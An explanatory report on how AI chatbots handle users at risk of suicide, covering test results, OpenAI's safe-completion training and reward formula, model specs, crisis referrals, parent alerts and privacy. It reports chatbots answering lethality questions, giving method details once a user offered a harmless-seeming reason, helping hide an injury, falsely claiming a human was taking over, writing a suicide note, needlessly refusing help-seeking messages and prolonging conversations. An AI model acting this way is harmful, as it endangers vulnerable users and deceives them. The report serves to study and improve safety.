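| ChatGPT (GPT-5.3) | 0.2% | 5.8% | 61.4% | 40.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48.2% | 0% | 95.4% | 60.6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 43.0% | 2.7% | 98.8% | 17.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15.8% | 14.3% | 64.8% | 85.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 16.7% | 0.2% | 80.0% | 37.8% |

For Claude and Grok, most of the protection at the highest risk level came from outside the model itself. ChatGPT showed the opposite pattern at that level, and Gemini's app answered more high-risk questions than its API did. An API test can therefore make a consumer product look more or less dangerous than it is.

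API results still matter because other companies build products on these models, including games and educational tools for children. A teenager may tell a character in a game that they want to die, and the developer may have added no safeguards. Cantor and colleagues tested the models without a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer can give a model. They therefore expect results for apps that have one to fall between the two sets of results.

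The wording of the question mattered as much as the route. All 743 direct API answers at the highest risk level were to three questions phrased as requests for facts. The other three questions at that level, which were open requests for help in making an attempt succeed, got no direct answers. The models were evidently better at recognising an open request for help with suicide than at recognising dangerous information.

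The two research teams also got very different results from almost the same model. Through the API, Gemini 3 Flash directly answered none of the high-risk questions for Stamatis and colleagues, but 65% of them for Cantor and colleagues, who used the preview version. Every chatbot in the RAND test always answered one low-risk question, an ordinary shopping query, but Gemini never answered it in the other test. The question was identical, so the difference must come from the version, the settings or the judge. Cantor's team compared its judge with human raters on 300 replies and found 96.3% agreement, which is a reason to trust its figures somewhat more.

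### Whether a factual answer is a failure

Most of the RAND questions contain no sign of distress. A nursing student, a journalist or a worried parent could ask them, and health agencies publish some of the answers. In these studies researchers asked the questions, so nobody was in danger, and it might seem unfair to blame a chatbot for answering.

But the chatbot did not know that, and it would have given much the same reply to anyone who sent those words. Its reply should therefore be judged by how well it serves everyone likely to send them. Some people who ask which method is most often fatal will be suicidal, and a student who needs the answer can find it in a journal, so a direct answer is a failure even when the person asking is a researcher. Refusing to give the national suicide rate is also a failure, because the answer helps many people and gives nobody the means to act.

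Refusing to answer can be harmful. Cantor and colleagues entered a message that disclosed suicidal thoughts and asked for advice, and Grok's app never answered it directly in 100 attempts. The measure counts a reply as indirect whether it refers the user to a helpline or simply declines to answer, so a low score could reflect either. Zuromski and colleagues cite a study in which only 4% of chatbot replies to questions about suicide contained evidence-based prevention advice.

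Single-question tests also miss most of what went wrong in the court cases. ChatGPT allegedly gave Adam Raine method information after he had disclosed suicide attempts, and a test that starts a new conversation for each question cannot show whether a model takes such a disclosure into account. It cannot measure emotional reliance either, which is why later researchers turned to multi-turn tests. According to Zuromski and colleagues, young people in particular tend to disclose risk indirectly and over several messages, but adults wrote nearly all the test prompts.

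Real conversations contain language that a test writer would be unlikely to invent. Stamatis and colleagues also examined 20,000 conversations with Ash that users had agreed to share. One user referred to suicidal thoughts in a private code, which the classifier missed but the model recognized. Clinicians confirmed 80 conversations about suicide or self-harm that the classifier had missed, and the model had provided crisis resources in 77 of them. The other three concerned self-harm without suicidal intent. The audit did not check whether users contacted any of those resources.

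## Safe completion: training a model to withhold the dangerous part and help with the rest

Before GPT-5, OpenAI mainly trained its models to refuse dangerous requests. In refusal training, developers sort requests into acceptable and unacceptable ones, then reward the model for answering the acceptable ones in full and declining the rest. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), a paper by OpenAI researchers, explains why the company adopted a different method for GPT-5.

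"From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions" mainly objects that refusal training makes a model judge the request instead of the answer. The researchers gave o3, an earlier OpenAI model, two requests for the same technical details about igniting a material used in fireworks. It answered the one that resembled an engineering exercise and refused the one with blunter wording, though the details would have been equally dangerous in both cases. Similarly, the Raines' complaint alleges that ChatGPT resisted a question about methods, then answered once Adam Raine gave a harmless reason for asking.

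Refusal training also does not reward the model for doing anything useful after it declines. A one-line apology is adequate for someone asking about weapons, but it ends the conversation for a person who has just disclosed suicidal thoughts, perhaps for the first time. If they already believe they are a burden, the reply may seem to confirm it.

### How OpenAI trains a model to do it

OpenAI teaches safe completion in two stages. Both build on deliberative alignment, an earlier method that trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers.

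The first stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from examples. Developers attach the relevant safety policy to a request and ask a reasoning model to consult the policy before answering. They record its reasoning and answer, and a second model with access to the policy filters out unsafe answers. The developers then train the new model on the original request, without the policy, paired with the recorded reasoning and answer, so that it learns to apply the policy without being shown it.

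In the older method, the model was instructed to either comply or refuse. Yuan and colleagues gave it three options. It can answer directly if the request is harmless. If the policy restricts the subject without banning it, the model can give general guidance and leave out the operational detail. If even a partial answer would be unsafe, it should decline, briefly explain why and offer constructive alternatives.

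The second stage is reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for replies that other models score highly. Each reply *i* gets a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward *r* is their product:

rᵢ = hᵢ · sᵢ

A reply that fully complies with the policy gets a safety score of 1, a severe or definite violation gets 0, and borderline violations fall in between. A reply can score high on helpfulness by doing what the user asked, or by supporting the user's "underlying well-being and goals" with a well-explained refusal and relevant alternatives. Because the scores are multiplied, a reply with a severe or definite violation gets zero even if it is helpful, and a safe but bare refusal gets a low score.

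To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before replying. The test set contained about 9,000 safety-related requests from real ChatGPT traffic, and a reasoning model graded four replies to each. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on requests with unclear intent and by 10 points on openly malicious ones. In the smaller models, safe completion improved safety on the unclear requests and left it about the same on the others. The version trained with safe completion also scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on malicious requests, on a four-point scale. But a bare refusal gets the lowest mark on that scale, so a model that always adds an alternative would score higher almost by definition.

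Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared replies to 2,000 requests. In the controlled pair, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies safe, and 87% of the refusal model's. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal model more helpful in 30%. The unsafe replies were also less harmful. On requests related to biological weapons, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe replies posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

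The paper's results do not measure how well the method works for suicidal users. They cover illicit behaviour, erotic content, hate and sensitive information, and the human reviewers saw only requests about illicit behaviour.

### A goodbye letter and three replies

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they want to die, and a few messages later asks it to write a goodbye letter to their parents.

A refusal-trained model asked to help write a suicide note might apologise and say it cannot help. This avoids assisting with the preparation, but the user can still write the note alone, and the model has not asked whether they are in immediate danger. Adding a helpline number improves the reply, but it leaves the call entirely up to the user, who had asked for help with something else.

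A model that complied fully would write a loving, well-organised letter, completing one of the preparations that clinicians treat as a warning sign. The letter could also remove a reason to stay alive, because the person may be holding back partly out of worry for their parents, and a letter meant to spare the parents guilt makes that worry easier to set aside.

In a good safe completion, the chatbot would decline in one sentence to write the suicide note, then ask directly whether the user is thinking of killing themselves now, whether they have done anything to hurt themselves and whether anyone is with them. If they are in immediate danger, it would urge them to call emergency services or a crisis line and to move away from anything they might use. It would also offer to help write a different message, perhaps a text telling a parent that they are having suicidal thoughts and asking the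 parent to come over or stay on the phone.

That message still lets the user tell their parents something important, which is part of what the user wanted, and the parents would read it while they could still help. Some parents are unsafe to tell or can't be reached, so the chatbot should be ready to suggest someone else. It would also need to keep declining to write the letter if the user asked again.

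Some invented scores show how the reward would treat the three replies.

| Reply | Helpfulness (h) | Safety (s) | Reward (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| The full letter | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Letter declined, questions about safety, offer of a message asking for help | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |

Refusal training would have rewarded the first and third replies equally, since both decline to write the letter. The new reward distinguishes between them, but only if the scoring models detect what is dangerous. These models score each reply in the context of the prompt, so if the prompt contained only the last message, they might classify the letter as an ordinary one from someone moving abroad.

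OpenAI says it now trains ChatGPT to connect such requests with earlier signs of distress, so that it can refuse, calm the situation and guide the user towards support. The company also says it does not want the model to overreact in ordinary conversations. Many people write farewell letters when they change jobs or leave home, and most of them have not mentioned dying.

### When part of an answer is already harmful

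Withholding detail works well when the detail is what makes an answer dangerous. Someone who knows in general terms how explosives work still can't easily build a bomb. OpenAI rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour based on this idea, so the model may give a broad overview of how car thieves operate but may not help anyone steal a car.

A restricted answer is usually the wrong response to questions about suicide methods, because a person may need very little information. Even a general overview with no practical steps could help someone choose a method. The model should instead decline and turn to the person's safety. It can still explain warning signs, treatment or how to support a friend, which carry no comparable risk.

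A suicide note is even harder to divide into safe and dangerous parts. A model might compromise by writing a gentler letter, leaving out any mention of death or adding a paragraph of hope, but the user could still leave it for their parents. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a research method that fits this case better because it preserves the model's refusal and steers the rest of the reply toward an explanation and constructive alternatives. Here, the model would refuse to write the letter and offer help in a separate message.

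The reward formula does not rule out the compromise. If the scoring models gave the gentler letter 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.7 for safety, its reward would be 0.63. That is less than the 0.8 for the good safe completion in the table, but more than the 0.5 for a clumsy one with perfect safety and a helpfulness of 0.5. The formula therefore allows a model to trade some safety for helpfulness whenever the scoring models rate a violation as borderline. To prevent that for suicide notes and method information, the scoring models would have to give even a mild version a safety score close to zero.

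Yuan and colleagues also found that the safe-completion model gave slightly more unsafe replies to openly malicious requests about illicit behaviour, and suggest that these extra failures were probably less severe. Accepting more failures because they are milder is worse for suicide than for many other subjects, where it may be acceptable. An answer that looks mild to a grader can still give a suicidal person enough information to act on.

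Fiction makes this harder because a request for a suicide note by a character in a story looks like thousands of legitimate requests. Safe completion should in principle handle it better than refusal training, since it judges the output, and the note is equally usable whatever the reason for writing it. But if the graders' policy allows novels to depict suicide, as it reasonably might, a complete fictional note can score as both safe and helpful.

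GPT-5 wrote a fictional suicide note for CCDH that GPT-4o had refused to write. In August 2026 Transluce, a research organisation that tests AI systems, found that newer models still sometimes struggled with creative writing and role-play about suicide. A model can help a novelist without producing the note. For example, it could write the scene in which a sister finds the letter and describe her reaction without quoting the text. Some writers would be annoyed not to get the full text, but they can write it themselves, and their inconvenience is small compared with the harm of giving a finished note to a suicidal user.

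### The October 2025 update

OpenAI changed how ChatGPT handles these conversations again two months after launching GPT-5. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, describing the features of sensitive conversations and of good and bad replies to them. It used the guides to train the model and to measure the result. One guide covers emotional reliance and how it differs from healthy use.

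More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors contributed, from a network of nearly 300 clinicians who have practised in 60 countries. Some wrote ideal replies, and others analysed or rated the models' answers. The table compares the August 15 version of GPT-5 with the one OpenAI deployed on October 3. The last two rows come from OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a supplement to the model's safety report.

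| Test | August version | October version |
|---|---|---|
| Hard suicide and self-harm conversations: reply meets the guide | 77% | 91% |
| Hard emotional-reliance conversations: reply meets the guide | 50% | 97% |
| Self-harm intent: reply does not break policy | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Self-harm instructions: reply does not break policy | 80.5% | 89.0% |

On the hard suicide conversations, the share of replies that fell short dropped from 23% to 9%. The improvement was smaller for requests for self-harm instructions, where about one reply in nine still broke OpenAI's policy. The largest improvement was on emotional reliance, where the August model had done worst, failing half of the conversations. OpenAI had not previously included emotional reliance in its standard pre-release safety tests.

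These failure rates come from conversations that OpenAI chose because they were especially likely to produce a bad reply, and it built the addendum's tests around cases that its existing models were handling poorly. A test of typical conversations would have given both versions nearly perfect scores and shown little difference between them. A 9% failure rate on the hard cases therefore doesn't mean that 9% of suicidal users receive a bad reply.

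Choosing cases this way can also exaggerate an improvement. If developers collect the questions that one model gets wrong, a different model of equal quality will probably do better on them, because it will make mistakes on different questions. This may explain some of the rise in the emotional reliance score from 50% to 97%, since OpenAI created that test for the October launch and then ran the August model on it. It is unlikely to explain most of the rise.

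For real conversations, OpenAI gives only a relative figure, an estimated 65% fall in replies about suicide and self-harm that did not fully meet its guide. That could mean a fall from 3% to about 1%, or from 0.3% to about 0.1%. The estimate also covers only the conversations that OpenAI's system detects, so if the system misses people who speak indirectly, the replies they received are left out.

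Clinicians also compared the new model with GPT-4o on difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. Across 630 replies, they found 52% fewer undesired answers from the new model. This is better evidence than an automated score because clinicians judged the replies, but it is again a relative figure. The raters also came from the network that helped write the ideal replies, so their ratings partly measure whether the model learned what that network wanted. Other clinicians might want something different.

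Clinicians rating the same reply agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time, which OpenAI describes as fair. How good that is depends on how many replies were bad. If half were, two people guessing at random would agree 50% of the time, and the clinicians' agreement would be about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. If only a fifth were bad, two people guessing in those proportions would agree 68% of the time, and the clinicians would have done only a little better than chance.

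Some of that disagreement is probably about tone or how soon to mention a helpline, and some may be about whether a reply was dangerous. The 91% is the share of replies that an automated grader judged to match OpenAI's guide, and a clinician reading the same conversations could reach a noticeably different figure.

The tests behind these scores were for OpenAI's internal use. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) announced an open benchmark, developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts, that covers everyday stress and difficult relationships as well as emergencies. This range matters for safe completion because a model can do well on emergencies by treating every sad message as an emergency.

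### The written rules

Grading requires a standard, and OpenAI and Anthropic both publish some of theirs. The most detailed passages on suicide are in the October 27, 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*. They keep the absolute ban on encouraging or enabling self-harm. They also say the model should tell users that they are not alone and people can help, and advise them to seek immediate help if they are in imminent danger.

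The 2025 revision added indirect signals of risk. If the context strongly suggests that someone's life is at risk, the model should respond as though the user had said so. In one example, a user mentions losing their job and being unable to pay the rent, then asks where to buy an everyday object that could be used for self-harm. OpenAI counts it as a violation to offer sympathy and then answer the question. The model should instead express concern for the user's safety and point them to help.

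In separate guidance on mental health, OpenAI tells the model to acknowledge the user's feelings, explore what they are going through and avoid diagnoses or unrealistic reassurance. It marks as wrong a reply that says the chatbot is not a therapist and then gives a helpline number, so a crisis referral alone does not meet OpenAI's own standard. In another example, about a stranger outside someone's home, OpenAI marks it as wrong for the model to say that it is contacting the police. The same principle would apply to ChatGPT's false claim to Zane Shamblin that a human was taking over.

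The two complete sample replies about suicide are warm, name a helpline and encourage the user to talk to someone, but neither asks a question, although asking is the first step in prevention. The rule against asking about intent is about illicit behaviour and need not stop a model from asking a suicidal user whether they are safe. In the goodbye-letter example, the model has already declined the letter and asks to find out how urgently the person needs help.

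In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users under 18, which call for extra care with self-harm and suicide, romantic role-play and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret. The principle on secrecy is directly relevant to the allegation that ChatGPT helped Adam Raine hide an injury from his family.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents the newest version of the *Model Spec*, dated October 29, 2026, as a reorganisation around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. A new subsection explains how a model should use earlier conversations and memories to understand what a person wants, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI's definition of care includes attending to people's circumstances and following relevant professional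 norms. Both the subsection and this definition support reading a request for a letter in light of what the user said earlier.

Faithfulness to a user's intent is a less suitable guide when the user says they intend to die. That intent may change within hours. OpenAI tells the model to consider what a person might want after reflection, but warns it not to replace the person's decision with its own prediction. With a suicidal user, the fixed ban on enabling self-harm gives clearer direction than trying to work out what they really want.

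The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new text similar to the old in philosophy and practice, with the red lines unchanged. He regretted that OpenAI now puts less emphasis on preventing physical harm when explaining the purpose of its highest-level rules. He also complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. A fictional suicide note requested by someone who was unhappy last week would be a more useful example.

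Anthropic, which makes Claude, has published a shorter protocol on suicide and self-harm. The company says it trains Claude to respond to distress with empathy, refer people to trained helpers and encourage them to contact people they trust. Claude should stay supportive but not act as a therapist. The protocol is also meant to prevent content that promotes or facilitates suicide, but it has no sample replies and does not mention suicide notes, so it is harder for an outsider to tell whether a particular reply breaks it.

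This partly reflects a different approach to writing rules. Claude's constitution, which sets out its intended character, states that Anthropic wants Claude to be "a good, wise, and virtuous agent" that uses judgement in real situations. Mowshowitz contrasts this emphasis on character with OpenAI's reliance on principles and rules. Good judgement might deal better with requests that no rule covers, but written examples are easier to train on and test.

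Anthropic's protocol is more specific about fiction. Its detection system looks for stories with significant themes of suicide as well as for users in distress, and either can bring up a banner with crisis services. Someone using a story to talk about themselves will see the banner, though a novelist may also see a helpline number they don't need. The protocol describes this detection only for Anthropic's consumer app.

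## Crisis referral: from a helpline number to a named person

A chatbot can decline a dangerous request and reply kindly, yet still leave a suicidal user alone with a phone number. Companies have built several kinds of crisis referral to prevent this, and these differ mainly in how much they leave to the user. They range from the simplest, a number the user has to decide to call, to the most forceful, in which the company itself contacts someone.

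### From a phone number to a text message

The simplest referral is a helpline named in the reply. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refer people who express suicidal intent to 988 in the United States, Samaritans in the United Kingdom and findahelpline.com elsewhere. Anthropic trains Claude to refer people to trained helpers, and in February 2026 Google's policy was that Gemini should redirect users to crisis resources. The model writes these referrals itself, so they are only as reliable as its other replies. OpenAI admitted in August 2025 that its safety training may degrade in long conversations.

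A classifier triggers banners such as the one in Claude's consumer app, so they do not depend on what the model writes. ChatGPT shows details of the 988 helpline in a panel headed "Help is available", and OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) says that local crisis resources also appear when ChatGPT refuses a request for self-harm instructions.

One-tap calling saves the user from copying a number and leaving the chat. It applies the idea behind means restriction in reverse, by making help easier to get. In August 2025 OpenAI planned to add one-click access to emergency services. Its May 2026 announcement shows the panel but does not mention that feature.

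OpenAI also routes some conversations to a different model when they show a sign of acute distress, according to the newsletter article *OpenAI adds parental controls and expert guidance to ChatGPT*. The company's stated reason is that its reasoning model applies safety guidelines more consistently (Axios, *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*, 2025). Routing does not connect the user to anyone, but it may improve the next reply, including any referral in it.

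### Alerts to parents

Since September 2025, parents have been able to link their ChatGPT account to their teenager's. If automated systems and human reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress, OpenAI may notify the parent by email, text message and push notification. Parents cannot read the conversations, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). The company expects some false alarms, but its *Introducing parental controls* argues that alerting a parent when there is no real danger is better than staying silent.

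In outside tests, delayed alerts have been the bigger problem. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, tested the alerts in November 2025 with messages that explicitly mentioned suicide and self-harm. The alerts took 24 hours or more to arrive, according to Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*. That is far too slow, because suicidal intent can rise within hours.

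In August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a version with stronger default protections. *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, from Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, reports a test on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating, but no parent alert arrived. OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its account-linking process, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026).

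A parent needs one alert per crisis, not one per message, so two alerts in 450 prompts may not be as bad as it sounds. The lack of any alerts on the new accounts is harder to excuse. OpenAI's systems may work better once an account has some history, but a parent who links an account would expect the alerts to work from the first day. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* points out that parents who have not linked an account get no alerts. Adam Raine's parents did not know how he was using ChatGPT, and parents in that position have little reason to link an account.

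### A contact chosen in advance

In May 2026 OpenAI introduced Trusted Contact, which lets an adult name one other adult for ChatGPT to notify in a crisis. The contact has a week to accept the invitation. If an automated system later detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to approach the contact directly. A small team of trained reviewers then reads the exchange. If they agree that the concern is serious, ChatGPT sends the contact a short message saying that self-harm came up and asking them to check in with the user.

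The message contains no details from the chat. OpenAI's help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* describes the trigger more narrowly, as talk of suicide. In it, OpenAI promises not to send a conversation to the reviewers under this feature unless the user has first seen the warning, and states that the feature is not an emergency service.

The warning is fair to the user and gives them a chance to reach out first, but it also gives someone who doesn't want to be stopped time to end the conversation or tell the contact that everything is fine. OpenAI aims to finish each review in under an hour. Zane Shamblin waited more than four hours for a helpline number while ChatGPT falsely promised him a human, so an alert within an hour could have reached someone while he was still writing.

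It is uncertain whether the team can keep to that hour. The campaigner Josh Golin told Engadget that it was hard to imagine OpenAI had hired enough people to review every troubling chat thoroughly, and asked how many chats the reviewers read each day. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of reviewers who cannot keep up.

Trusted Contact is also easy to miss. A producer opened a new account for NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), and the app never mentioned the feature during set-up. When she asked about it by voice, ChatGPT suggested that she might be thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that the feature does not yet work in voice conversations, and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it to someone who types about suicidal thoughts. That person would then still have to open the settings, choose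 a contact and wait for them to accept.

Holly Wilcox, who directs the Center for Suicide Prevention at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that OpenAI should ideally offer the feature to everyone before an emergency. People who have been suicidal seem to want this too. In focus groups run by the psychologist Ursula Whiteside, members of peer support groups asked for a contact they could set up while they were thinking clearly. But these participants already had others to turn to. The psychologist Jennifer Lockman doubts that a chatbot's prompt will persuade someone who has never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts and believes they are a burden. Such a person may find naming a contact almost as hard as calling for help.

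### How rare the messages are

Any automatic alert has to find a small number of messages among very many ordinary ones. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first counts users and leaves out implicit signs, while the second counts messages and includes them.

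OpenAI calls both figures initial estimates that may change materially as its definitions, its methods and its users' behaviour change. It adds that small differences in measurement matter a great deal for something this rare. If a detection system wrongly flagged one ordinary message in 2,000, those errors alone would produce an estimate of 0.05%, even if nobody had written about suicide. A system could equally miss people who write indirectly, if it recognises only familiar phrases. The estimates are good enough to show that the number of people is large, but not whether it rose or fell by a third from one year to the next.

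The same rarity makes individual flags unreliable. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of the messages with signs of suicidal ideation and wrongly flags only 1% of the rest. These rates are invented but would be respectable. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain such signs, so a million messages would include 500 that the classifier should flag.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
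| Messages with signs of ideation or intent | 475 | 25 | 500 |
| All other messages | 9,995 | 989,505 | 999,500 |
| Total | 10,470 | 989,530 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,470 flags, 475 are correct, or 4.5%. The classifier has a low error rate on each kind of message, but ordinary messages outnumber the others by about 2,000 to one, so wrongly flagging even 1% of them produces about 21 false flags for every correct one. For half of the flags to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one ordinary message in 2,100. Developers can usually get closer to that rate by requiring stronger evidence for a flag, but then the classifier misses more than 25 of the 500.

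Twenty-one false flags for every correct one may be acceptable if a flag only triggers a banner. A nurse revising for an exam sees a helpline number she doesn't need and carries on. The main drawback is that people who often see the banner unnecessarily may stop noticing it, even when they need it.

Using the same classifier to decide when to call the police would be indefensible. The police would visit about 21 people who had shown no sign of suicidal thoughts for each one who had. Many of the 475 correct flags would come from people with no plan and no intention of acting. If one in ten of those correct flags came from someone in immediate danger, fewer than one visit in 200 would reach a person in that danger.

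Human reviewers can remove most of the errors before anyone outside the company hears about them, but reviewing every flag would take a large staff. A service with a billion messages a day would produce about 10.5 million flags, and if each reviewer handled 200 a day, it would need more than 52,000 reviewers. A small team can therefore work only if the system sends it a tiny fraction of the messages that would trigger a banner.

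Looking at more than one message is a better way to choose that part. After one flag, the odds that the user is showing signs of ideation are about 1 to 21. If a second message from the same user gave independent evidence of equal strength, the odds would rise to about 4.5 to 1, or 82%. In practice, errors are not independent, since a novelist who sets off the classifier once will probably do so again. But repeated flags are much stronger evidence than a single one when someone is writing about their own life, and OpenAI's systems allegedly recorded 377 flags for Raine.

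It makes sense to require different levels of evidence for different responses. Weak evidence is enough to show a banner or route the conversation to a more careful model, because a mistake does the user little harm. An alert to a parent or friend needs stronger evidence and human review.

### Whether a referral leads to help

The studies of lifeline callers and of suicide deaths after 988 opened suggest that helplines help the people who reach them, which is a good reason for a chatbot to name one. The studies do not show how many people would call because a chatbot told them to.

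OpenAI's published figures on these conversations don't include that number. They measure whether ChatGPT's reply met the company's standards. ChatGPT did recommend 988 to Sophie Rottenberg, according to Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), but it is unclear whether she ever contacted it. In the same piece, Wilcox argues that a person who intends to die needs a connection to a human trained to assess suicide risk, and that AI tools do not provide one.

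The research found that warm handoffs work better than electronic referrals. This supports Wilcox, because a helpline number from a chatbot is the weakest form of electronic referral. Some users, like Alice Carrier and Raine, also believe that asking for help has already failed them.

Companies could measure much of what users do after a crisis referral. If an app has a call button, the company can count how many people press it, but not how many stay on the line. A helpline could ask callers how they heard of it. OpenAI told NPR that it had seen "good adoption" of Trusted Contact but gave no numbers. It would be easy to publish the number of users with a confirmed contact without revealing anything about individual users. California now requires companion chatbots to make crisis referrals, which makes it more important to know whether people act on them.

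### Whether to keep the user talking

Companies also differ on what a chatbot should do after giving a referral. Google's stated policy for Gemini was to redirect the user without continuing the conversation, while OpenAI lets ChatGPT keep talking. Clinicians and critics of the industry disagree about which approach is safer, partly because they have different kinds of invitation in mind.

Sentio University's *Are Large Language Models Clinically Safe in Mental Health Crises?* reports how six chatbots scored on the five safe behaviours that four clinicians drew up, which include inviting the user to keep talking. The researchers used 180 prompts about suicidal intent, violence, abuse, psychosis and danger to children. Claude had the highest average, 0.88 out of 1. ChatGPT scored 1.0 for empathy but came near the bottom overall because it often failed to name the risk or offer a next step.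 Claude and Grok 3 each scored 0.83 for inviting the user to continue, while the other four, including ChatGPT and Gemini, rarely or never did so.

Grok 3 also gave no hotline or other specific resource, so it would have kept many people in crisis talking without telling them whom else to contact. Sentio gave it credit for inviting the user to keep talking, but treats whether a chatbot should do so as an open question. Continuing the conversation may help the user feel supported and gain time until they reach a human. But it may be more responsible for a system that cannot ensure anyone's safety to stop and insist that the user contact someone.

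Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, found that a model withdrew from the conversation. They asked 43 American therapists and trainees to play five fictional clients in conversation with OLMo-2-32b, a model whose training data and code are public. Each client disclosed seven risk factors, including hopelessness, a past suicide attempt and past self-harm without suicidal intent, one per message and in a different order. The participants worded each disclosure themselves and marked the reply for the same five behaviours, which produced 829 marked replies.

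The model's replies almost always expressed empathy and told the user to seek help. They named a specific resource in 41% of cases and invited the user to continue the conversation in 14%. These invitations became rarer as the conversation went on. When the disclosure was past self-harm, the estimated chance of an invitation fell from about 5% in the first turn to 0.8% in the seventh. Over the same turns, the replies became more likely to acknowledge the risk. Judd and colleagues fear that this combination could feel like rejection to someone who had turned to a chatbot to avoid being judged.

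This is a reasonable worry, though the drop is small in absolute terms because the model seldom invited anyone to continue. The study's design also makes it impossible to tell what caused the drop. Every turn added both a risk factor and more text, so the model may have been reacting to the length of the conversation. A comparison with seven messages on an unrelated topic, such as a kitchen renovation, would separate the two. Judd and colleagues tested one model and say that their rates may not apply to others. GPT-5 did almost the opposite in the CCDH test, so not all models withdraw.

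Critics see a chatbot's encouragement to keep talking as a way to hold the user's attention. Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026), summarising a TechCrunch report, says that Common Sense Media found engagement cues "pervasive even in crisis situations". The teen version had largely dropped follow-up questions but still invited teenagers to stay in other ways. It also still acted like an always-available friend, according to *ChatGPT for Teens’ Safety Guardrails Fail to Flag Crises or Limit Engagement* (Maxwell, 2026).

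The suspicion that OpenAI wrote its crisis replies to increase use has some basis in the company's past decisions. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that one update made it prolong conversations and validate users too much, but OpenAI gave more weight to performance metrics. That decision concerned ChatGPT in general, so it doesn't prove the suspicion about crisis replies. A reply can also have the wrong effect without anyone intending it.

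A useful test, which has to work without knowing the company's motives, is whether the conversation leads towards another person once the user accepts the invitation and keeps talking. The chatbot might ask whether the user is safe, find out who is nearby, help write a message to a sister or stay until she answers. An invitation that offers only more time with the chatbot fails the test.

Some real replies are easy to sort this way. In one of OpenAI's sample conversations, a frightened user believes that aircraft are controlling their thoughts. The model reply passes because it suggests a professional, a friend or a doctor and names 988 before inviting the user to keep talking and say what is most frightening. 404 Media reports that ChatGPT told Austin Gordon, whose death by suicide led to a lawsuit against OpenAI, to keep coming back for as long as he wanted. He was describing a painful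 breakup and was not discussing suicide in that exchange, but the reply fails because it mentioned nobody else he could talk to. Both replies would get the point for an invitation on the clinicians' scale.

Another of OpenAI's samples is harder to judge. A user says they prefer talking to AI over real people. The chatbot tells them they deserve connection with others, says it is available at any time, and asks what makes it easier to talk to. The question could reveal what stops the user from confiding in people, or it could start a long conversation about the chatbot's advantages. Readers would need to see the next few replies to know which.

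Researchers could add a second check in which a simulated user says they are leaving to phone a friend. A good reply would help them go at once. The companion apps that pleaded with departing users would fail, and so would a general-purpose chatbot that replied with another question. For fairness, the test should also include users who have nobody safe to call, because a chatbot may need several messages to guide them to other people, such as a helpline or a doctor.

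### Privacy and the police

OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police in order to respect people's privacy, "given the uniquely private nature of ChatGPT interactions".

Privacy is partly a safety concern. People who expect a chatbot to send someone to their door may hide suicidal thoughts from it, as Rottenberg hid hers from her therapist, and the chatbot then cannot encourage them to tell someone else. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, people with more serious conditions were less willing to have a chatbot bring in outside help, so the users in most danger may be the first to stop disclosing their thoughts. A police visit can also frighten or humiliate a person in crisis, and sometimes puts them in physical danger.

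A strict privacy rule leaves some people without help they might have wanted. Joshua Enneking may have been hoping that someone would stop him, and Raine allegedly wrote that he hoped someone would. A therapist who heard what they told ChatGPT would have been allowed, and often required, to break confidentiality. Medical confidentiality has long had this exception, and patients still confide in their doctors.

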